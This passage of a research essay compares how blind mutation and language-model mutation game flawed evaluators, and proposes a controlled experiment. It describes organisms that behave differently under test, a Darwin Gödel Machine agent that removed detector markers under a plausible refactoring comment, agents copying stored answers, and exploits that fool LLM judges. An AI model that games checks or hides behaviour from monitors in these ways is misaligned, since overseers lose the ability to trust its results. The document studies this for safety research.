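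Lehman and colleagues describe a system that first placed each new mutant in a separate test environment and timed how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates should therefore never have improved, but after staying constant at first, they began to rise.

After some confusion, Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, but to replicate faster than before in the main environment. Their measured replication rate in the test was zero, so none appeared faster than its parent and they all passed. Deleting mutants that replicated very slowly would have caught them, but would also have removed the harmful mutations Ofria wanted to study.

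Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main environment. The organisms could no longer tell the two apart, but their replication rates kept improving because they had evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time might not perform it during the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards.

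Random behaviour can be an effective way to evade a single test. If an organism performs a task with probability p, the chance that it skips the task in the test and performs it on a given later occasion is (1 − p) × p, which is highest when p is one half. The system tested an organism only when it mutated, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed were not tested again, and one lucky pass could start a line of faster organisms. With p at one half, five independent tests would have cut the chance of passing from 50% to about 3%, but with enough mutants some would still have passed.

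Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

The mutations behind this behavior were random, and nothing in the system represented the purpose of the test. The test deleted organisms with mutations that sped up replication everywhere, so the mutations that survived and spread were those that sped it up everywhere except under test. The result looks like deliberate deception, and Lehman and colleagues compare it to playing dead in front of a predator.

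The same selection pressure arises whenever a search penalises a trait in a test and rewards it elsewhere, provided that a candidate can distinguish the test from other conditions or vary its behaviour at random. This applies to both blind and language-model mutation. A language model might find such an exploit sooner, because it can write a branch for the test conditions in one step, as one did in some GPU kernels that it openly tuned to benchmark sizes.

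Ofria noticed the problem only because he also measured replication outside the test. He could not have found it from the test results alone, and finding it by reading the organisms' code would have been slow.

### A coding agent that removed its markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses language-model mutation, one candidate changed the evidence. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model view files, edit code and run commands. To produce a child, an agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The underlying language model does not change.

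When its prompt became very long, the model sometimes made up its use of tools. In one example, it wrote out the results of a test run, including a message that all six tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They tested each agent on three programming tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if its logs contained no made-up tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

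The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. The model saw this record in its prompt, so when it made up a tool result, it tended to copy the markers too. The detector searched the model's own text for these markers, and any it found meant the model had imitated a tool call.

Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 without gaming the detector. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting claims about tools that the model had not used. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped adding the markers to the record, despite an instruction not to change them. The model still made up results, but it no longer had any markers to copy into them, so the detector found none.

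The edit looks like routine tidying. It replaces three marked entries with a single structured record of the same information: the tool's name, its input and its result. A comment says to use a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved the change.

A blind operator could also have disabled the detector by deleting the lines that added the markers, much as one of GenProg's programs deleted the files of correct answers. The language model's version was harder to notice because it left a working record in place and came with a reason for the change. Making such a change look like an improvement probably requires an informed operator.

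It is less clear that the model meant to disable the detector. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent and quote no reasoning about how to avoid detection. The model may simply have adopted the new format despite the instruction. They also report, without giving rates, that gaming was more frequent when the checking code was visible, which suggests that knowing about the detector can direct edits towards it.

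Sakana AI, which worked on the project, describes the made-up test results as reward hacking too in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. In the paper, those results are the fault that the new score was supposed to correct. Removing the markers is the better example of specification gaming, because it raised the score without fixing the fault.

Sakana AI notes that the system keeps a traceable record of every change, which let the team catch the exploit quickly. A blind search can keep such a record too, but a language model's changes usually have a recognisable purpose, so a reviewer can compare the stated purpose of each change with its effect.

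### Auditing readable code and stated reasons

Some people would therefore expect exploits from language-model mutation to be easier to find, because a person or another model can read the code and the mutation operator may explain what it has done. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that found stored answers in their workspace. On a set of contract-analysis tasks, the agents scored 100% with the stored answers and 68.1% without them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected answer exactly, whereas a random operator leaves no reasoning to read.

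Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) offer the best support for this view in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with tests the agents could read and edit. To detect reward hacking, they used held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and language-model judges that read the problem and the final code. People reviewed the suspicious cases.

On the 145 problems with clear specifications, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known reward hacking. This is encouraging but rests on very few cases, because the judges were tested on solutions by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which together hardcoded answers on only about four of those problems. Gabor and colleagues also didn't review every solution that passed all the checks, so they could have missed some reward hacking.

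The judge, GPT-5, did worse on the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. It missed two cases, both on a problem with an incorrect test. It could see the code but not the tests, so a program altered to satisfy the bad test may have looked like an honest mistake.

Held-out tests were less reliable than the judge. Across the three agents the team studied most closely, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, and three were partial methods that fitted the visible tests. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

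A partial method might solve small inputs properly and return a fixed answer for large ones. Because it solves part of the problem, it can look like a reasonable attempt, which makes it harder to classify than a list of stored answers. Gabor and colleagues count partial methods as undesirable behaviour but not as reward hacking. Three of Claude Code's partial methods passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problem's test cases covered too little.

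Judges will probably have more trouble with larger programs. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found that judges were much worse at detecting hacks in longer records of agents at work. They tested judges on 517 conversations, about half of which contained a reward hack. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The scores penalize both missed hacks and false alarms.

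Judges were fairly good at identifying mechanical hacks, such as edited tests. They were much worse at hacks that depended on context or intent, such as misusing a tool or relying on leaked information. Human reviewers did well on both. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges were often misled into concluding that nothing was wrong when an agent acknowledged that its code was inefficient or the user accepted the result.

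The two studies' results differ partly because their hacks came from different sources. The hacks in *EvilGenie* arose while agents worked on short contest programs. Deshpande and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write conversations containing subtle hacks, so their test was probably harder than a typical audit. It may also make human readers seem better at spotting hacks than they are, because the team dropped the examples that its human reviewers rejected.

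*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. Many of these rationales presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An auditor can learn a lot from such an explanation if they know what the user wanted, but otherwise it may wrongly reassure them.

In an evolutionary search, a judge can compare a candidate with its relatives, which makes exploits somewhat easier to notice. Deshpande and colleagues found that comparison works best when most of the examples contain no exploit. Comparison should therefore help most when an exploit first appears and least once copies of it have filled the population.

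Some systems use a judge during the search. Ishibashi and colleagues' Vesper system prevents flagged programs from becoming parents, which stops a detected exploit from spreading. But this also makes the judge part of selection, like the isolated test that Ofria used. Suppose a search produces 30 exploits and the judge has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. That exploit may then have the best score in the population, and its descendants will inherit whatever made it look legitimate.

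Selection could also favor programs that fool the judge under blind mutation, but a language model can produce many more versions that look reasonable to a judge. Using a second judge only on the final candidates would avoid selecting for programs that fool the second judge. It would need to differ from the first, since a program that has passed one model's inspection may easily pass it again.

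## What a fair comparison would require

No published study seems to have run blind mutation and language-model mutation against the same flawed evaluator and counted the exploits. A few come close, either by swapping one operator for the other or by counting wrong solutions from each.

### Experiments that swapped the operator

*EvoMO-SR* replaced its language model with random subtree mutation and ran each operator five times on each of two problems. It compared the errors of the final formulas but did not count exploits. Ten runs per operator would have been too few anyway, since an exploit that appears in 2.5% of runs would be absent from all ten about 78% of the time.

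The paper does describe an exploit elsewhere, in a comparison with LLM-SR, an older system that also uses a language model. The task was to find a formula for the acceleration of an oscillating object from data such as its position and velocity. LLM-SR sometimes ignored the forces on the object and estimated the acceleration from the change in velocity between neighbouring rows of data. This worked because the rows were in time order, 0.002 seconds apart. The shortcut also passed the held-out test, whose rows had the same order and spacing, but it would have failed if the rows had been shuffled.

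LLM-SR's final formulas used this shortcut in 1 of 20 runs on one problem and 6 of 20 on the other, while EvoMO-SR's never did. Both systems used the same small Llama model, so the prompt or the rest of the loop can evidently matter a lot. A random tree operator could take the shortcut only if its list of functions included one that compares neighbouring rows, so a fair test has to give both operators the same functions.

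In *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (2025), Brownlee, Callan and colleagues extended their JCodec experiment to five Java projects and three language models. They assumed that the tests were valid and did not report how many edits gained speed by deleting untested work. Their code and results are public, so auditing the winning edits may be the easiest way to get a first count of such edits for each kind of mutation.

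### A misleading comparison from program repair

Program repair researchers have already published counts for both kinds of edit on Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs in Java projects. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, then check by hand whether it fixes the bug. *APPT* (2023) gives figures for PraPR, which applies fixed kinds of edit to compiled Java code. *PSearch* (2025) and *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) give figures for the language-model systems PSearch and D4C.

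| Tool | Source of the edits | Bugs with a plausible patch | Not correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraPR | Fixed kinds of edit | 148 | 105 (71%) |
| PSearch | Language model | 280 | 79 (28%) |
| D4C | Language model | 210 | 30 (14%) |

Older blind tools look even worse. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites the 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, in which 92% to 98% of the accepted patches from three techniques were wrong. According to *Astor* (2018), the vast majority of those patches avoided the bug by deleting functionality.

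The figures showing that blind mutation games its tests several times as often as a language model come from separate experiments with different budgets. D4C took only ten samples per bug, and a tool that tries thousands of patches has more chances to hit a gap in the tests. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (Krafczyk and Schmid, 2026) also points out that language models' training data included Defects4J. A model that has memorized the human fix will appear not to game the tests on these bugs, but may behave differently on new ones. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ten repair tools in which most patches were wrong whichever method produced them.

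### Other differences between the old and new cases

The famous exploits found by blind mutation come mostly from simulated bodies, and those found by language models mostly from source code. A naive comparison therefore makes language-model exploits look harder to notice, because anyone can see a robot fall over, but only someone who reads the code or checks the output can see a false list length. It also makes them look more sophisticated, because Sims's creatures had no way to do something like redefine a Python object. On speed, the comparison probably favors blind mutation, which works well when small changes each raise the score a little, as they often did with the flaws in simulated physics that Lehman and colleagues describe.

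A language model may have read the task description or even the evaluator's source code, while a random operator can use neither. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) gave a genetic programming system only columns of numbers, but gave the language-model systems the meanings of the variables as well. This extra information should make language-model mutation look faster and better aimed. A naive comparison can't show which piece of information made the difference.

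Either operator can look more prone to exploits if it gets more evaluations. On one of their Java projects, Brownlee and colleagues evaluated 1,000 random statement edits in 818 seconds. In the same time, they could have generated and evaluated only 127 edits from OpenAI's model or 11 from Mistral's. If every edit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, whichever operator produced it, the chance of finding at least one in 818 seconds would be 63% for random edits, 12% for OpenAI's model and 1% for Mistral's. Comparing runs of equal duration therefore makes the faster operator look more prone to exploits, while comparing equal numbers of evaluations ignores how slow the language models are. On a project with slow tests, however, the search with OpenAI's model took only 5% longer than the one with random edits.

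Blind mutation looks more capable in a large population that keeps some poor programs than in a strict (1+1) loop, which discards the poor intermediate programs that a complicated exploit may need. Selection could therefore bias a comparison for or against blind mutation, depending on which searches are compared.

Language models also tend to make bigger edits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to speed up computer systems, reports that reward hacking became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of editing marked passages. One program, meant to balance the load across a model's "experts" (specialised parts of its network), did so by giving 97% of them zero weight. Any difference in gaming between whole-file rewrites and one-statement random edits may therefore come from the size of the edits rather than from the language model.

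Finally, the cases reached the public in different ways. The classic collection favours surprising stories, but Oved and colleagues examined logged runs, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes its exploits in an appendix. Logs and appendices like these also preserve the dull cases. A reader who overlooks this difference would therefore think that blind mutation finds rarer and more ingenious exploits than it does.

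### Evaluators with known flaws

A fair test would have both operators edit programs in the same small language, from the same starting program and under the same selection rule. Gurkan and colleagues have already built most of this for their matched mutation chains. Both operators produce valid programs in one typed language, and the model gets up to five retries when its program is invalid. But their experiment had no evaluator, and their programs steer an agent around a grid, which leaves little room for exploits that involve data. A small language for handling lists would work better.

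The sorting task could then have four planted flaws, one per evaluator:

| | A programmer might guess it | Nobody could guess it without seeing the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Needs one edit | An empty list gets full marks | Any output that starts with 7 gets full marks |
| Needs three edits together | Any output that starts with 1, 2, 3 gets full marks | Any output that starts with 7, 2, 9 gets full marks |

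If the random operator draws all numbers with equal chance, it should find 1, 2, 3 and 7, 2, 9 equally often. A language model that hasn't seen the evaluator should find 1, 2, 3 more often, because people often write that sequence in tests. The difference in how often the model finds the two flaws measures what its training contributes, separately from its ability to make three edits at once.

Planted flaws may differ from the ones people make by accident, so the test also needs accidental ones. Two known evaluators fit a list language well. The transaction scheduler accepts lists with missing items, and the memory-compression evaluator accepted lists with too many. But we know about these flaws because language-model searches found them, so using them may favour the language model.

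Krafczyk and Schmid provide naturally occurring test flaws that tend to favor blind mutation. For 59 of the 835 Defects4J bugs, they could make every test pass by deleting a single statement, although the human fix did more than delete code. These bugs would need a separate experiment in Java, for which Brownlee and colleagues' software already has both blind and language-model operators. Another 180 bugs are unsuitable, many because their tests give inconsistent results, so a lucky pass could look like an exploit.

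Edit size needs its own control. If the model may change only one statement at a time, it loses the ability to make several matching edits at once, which is supposed to be its main advantage. If it may rewrite everything, it differs from blind mutation in both edit size and knowledge. Running both the model and blind mutation at each edit size would separate the effect of edit size from the effect of knowledge.

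Each flawed evaluator also needs a repaired copy that never influences the search. A candidate that scores well on the flawed evaluator but badly on the repaired one probably exploits the flaw.

### What to hide from the model

Further arms can show which information matters. All of them keep the scores, because even the random operator's search uses scores for selection.

| Arm | Task text | Meaningful names | Evaluator source |
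|---|---|---|---|
| Random operator | cannot use it | cannot use them | cannot use it |
| Model, full information | shown | shown | shown |
| Model without the task text | hidden | shown | shown |
| Model without names | shown | hidden | shown |
| Model without the source | shown | shown | hidden |
| Model with none of these | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The last arm is necessary because the sources of information overlap. If the task text and the evaluator's source code both reveal the flaw, hiding only one may change nothing. The hiding must also be thorough, because a function name like count_sorted_pairs in the evaluator reveals the task even when the task text is missing.

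Hiding the evaluator's source also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the model. A better test of whether the model aims at the flaw would score every candidate with the flawed evaluator, but show the model the flawed evaluator's source in half of the runs and the repaired evaluator's source in the other half. The two prompts would differ by only a line or two. This goes further than Gallego's redaction of the held-out setting because it changes what the model knows about the flaw itself.

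The cleanest data would come from the first proposal in each run, before selection has acted. If exploits are more common among first proposals when the model has read the flawed source, its mutations are directed at the flaw.

### What to measure

The experimenters should record how many evaluations and tokens, and how much time and money, each method uses before it produces its first exploit. They should include failed attempts, retries and any tests an agent runs before it submits a program.

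The analysis has to include runs that end without an exploit. Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 8,000 chance per proposal and each run lasts 200 proposals. The few runs that find it will take about 100 proposals on average, although the true average wait is 8,000. Survival analysis accounts for the other runs by treating their waiting times as longer than 200 proposals.

A run should count as gamed if its final best program is an exploit. Experimenters should also note whether a genuine solution appeared before the exploit. Oved and colleagues needed about six re-runs per search to check for exploits, instead of 200, because they re-ran only candidates that would take the lead. They suggest storing one number per candidate, such as the share of transactions it schedules, to make re-runs unnecessary.

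People should judge how noticeable the exploits are, since automatic detectors are not yet good enough. Williams and colleagues tested six detectors of wrong patches and found that picking patches at random did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. The evaluation of D4C used a sensible procedure, in which two people judged each patch independently and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers in the new test would see exploits mixed with genuine improvements and have a fixed time to judge each program. They wouldn't know which operator wrote a program or whether its evaluator had a flaw.

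Hiding from reviewers whether a program came from blind mutation or a language model is difficult because comments and tidy names suggest a language model. Removing them would hide the source but might also make the exploit less convincing. One group of reviewers could therefore read the programs as written, and another could read them with comments removed and names replaced.

### How many runs

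Suppose that we want to distinguish the 2.5% rate of the scheduling runs from a rate of 10%. The usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.1144 / 0.005625, or about 160 runs per arm. On average, 4 of the 160 runs would be gamed in one arm and 16 in the other. With counts this small, an exact test is safer and needs roughly 190.

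| Rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 2.5% and 5% | about 900 |
| 2.5% and 10% | about 160 |
| 10% and 40% | about 30 |

The last two rows have the same fourfold ratio, but the higher rates need far fewer runs, which is a good reason to plant flaws that are fairly easy to find.

In Oved and colleagues' experiments, 40 runs of 200 iterations used 194 million tokens on average, so an arm of 160 runs would use about 780 million. At the prices Ishibashi and colleagues paid, that would cost between about $800 and $7,600. For each evaluator, the five model arms in the table would cost between $4,000 and $38,000 in total, and the random arm would cost almost nothing. Programs in a small language are shorter, so the actual cost of the model arms should be lower.

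The reviewers need more exploits than 160 runs are likely to produce. By the same formula, distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 60 exploits from each operator. If 2.5% of an operator's runs are gamed, it would take 2,400 runs to produce that many, but at 40% it would take only 150.

A fair comparison would require evaluators with different flaws, because more runs on one evaluator don't show how the operators would behave on others. With 20 different flaws, one could count how many each operator exploits more often. If there are no ties, one operator would have to exploit at least 15 of the 20 more often than the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a sign test.

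### Results for and against each claim

The claim that language-model mutation finds exploits sooner would gain support if it needed fewer evaluations and less money than blind mutation on most of the natural flaws. It would also need to reach the exploit before a genuine solution more often than blind mutation does. If blind mutation needed no more evaluations and no more money, that would count against the claim. A split result is quite likely, with the language model needing fewer evaluations but costing more. The claim would then hold only where evaluations are slow or expensive. If the language model's advantage disappeared once both operators made edits of the same size, that would suggest the advantage came from edit size rather than knowledge of the flaw.

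The swapped source code is the most important test of aim. A higher rate of exploits among first proposals after the model has read the flawed version would show that its mutations are directed, but not that it knew the user would object. Equal rates would count against aim, provided that the experiment was large enough to detect a modest difference and that the model could find the flaw when asked. If the model's ability to find the flaw wasn't tested, equal rates might only mean that it hadn't understood the code.

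The claim that a language model's exploits are harder to notice requires reviewers to miss them more often than the random operator's exploits of the same flaw. If the flaws differed, the language model might have found ones that are harder to see. If reviewers caught both equally often, or caught the language model's more often because its code was easier to read, the claim would be wrong for programs of the size tested. If the difference appeared only when reviewers could see the comments and names, the danger would come from how the model presents an exploit, and reviewers could reduce it by checking a program's outputs before reading its explanation.
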